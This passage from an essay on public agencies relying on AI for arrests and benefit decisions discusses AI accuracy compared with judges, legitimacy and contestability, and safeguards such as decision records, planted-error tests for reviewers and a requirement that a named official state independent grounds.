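Police should probably treat the email as an anonymous tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Police searched him and found one, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the tip did not justify the search, because nothing showed that the caller had reliable knowledge of a crime. An email with trial records attached gives police far more to check. But the model might have misread the records, so police would still need to get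 the originals from another source before relying on them.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Suppose careful tests show that an AI decides a certain kind of case much better than officials do. One side argues that the official should then follow the AI's decision. A person whom the police wrongly jail gains nothing from knowing that a human made the mistake, and an official who relies on her own judgement instead will jail more innocent people.

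Human judges may also follow the law less closely than this debate often assumes. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which applied the precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used the newer GPT-5 to repeat a second experiment, in which judges had paid little attention to the law. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side.

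These experiments supply the facts, but in a real case the facts are often what has to be decided. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's file but could not correctly pick out the notes relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but an agency would need to show this on its own files. That would be hard where nobody ever learns the right answer, as with most of New York's gunshot alerts.

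The other side argues that accuracy would not be enough even if an agency could prove it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned of "algocracy", in which algorithms increasingly shape how a society governs people. He compared it to rule by experts, arguing that knowing more than other people does not give someone the right to rule them, and that public decisions lose legitimacy if the people subject to them can't understand how they are made or take part in making them.

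This objection is strongest when the state uses force. A suspect accused of being in a shop on Tuesday can show that he was in another city, but he can't rebut a claim that the model is right 99 times in 100. A supporter of AI could reply that a chatbot can give reasons too, often better written than an official's. Those may not be the reasons that produced its answer, but people also invent reasons for decisions they have already made. Whether the stated reason is the real one matters less to the suspect than whether it makes a claim he can disprove.

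The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because letting people contest a decision often makes it more accurate. Michigan's claimants, for example, knew which weeks they had worked, and no system could reliably have inferred that from their quarterly wages alone. A fair test should therefore compare the AI with officials who have heard from the person affected, as well as with officials who have read only the same file.

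A conflict remains when the AI has considered everything the person can say and still offers no reason that anyone can check. It makes sense to decide such cases by the action the state would take. Police could follow unexplained advice to release a suspect or look for more evidence, and a benefits agency could follow it to pay a claim. But police should not arrest anyone because of such advice, and the agency should not stop a payment because of it. This rule would let some guilty people go free, but criminal courts already accept that when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

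### Records, tests and a named official

A record of how an official used AI would make mistakes easier to trace. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues that organisations keep relevant information from every stage of an automated decision, which they call reviewability. For a police report, the record could include the officer's question, the model and version, the full answer and any changes the officer made. With such a record, West Midlands Police could have found the source of its invented match in minutes. A court could also see whether two outputs that seemed to confirm each other came from the same model.

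Records mostly help after something has gone wrong. Testing can help earlier, provided that it covers the official as well as the AI. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into a bag to see whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could similarly slip recommendations it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' work, and intercept any they approve before a claimant is affected. If reviewers caught 60 percent of these and the AI was wrong 1 percent of the time, about

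0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4 percent

of final decisions would still contain an AI error. This would give the agency the evidence that Green asked for, and reviewers would get regular practice. The estimate would be too optimistic, though, if the AI's real mistakes were harder to spot than the planted ones.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with similar members of the public and found that the cadets were better at judging when to trust AI advice. Their military education may explain this, but so may how the academy selects applicants.

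The most direct safeguard is to require a named official to state independent grounds before the state arrests somebody or stops a payment. She could say, for example, that a bank record places the suspect in the shop. The AI can find the record for her, as long as she reads it herself and also looks for contrary evidence. Having the AI write her grounds should not satisfy the rule.

Without enough time or authority, the named official would become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. If an agency gives her four minutes per case, the agency should answer for what she misses. She also needs to be free to disagree with the AI without proving it wrong, because the rule's only test is whether she has found enough evidence to act. Some advice will fail that test even when it is correct. For example, the police could not detain a man solely because an AI predicts that he will commit a violent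 crime next year.
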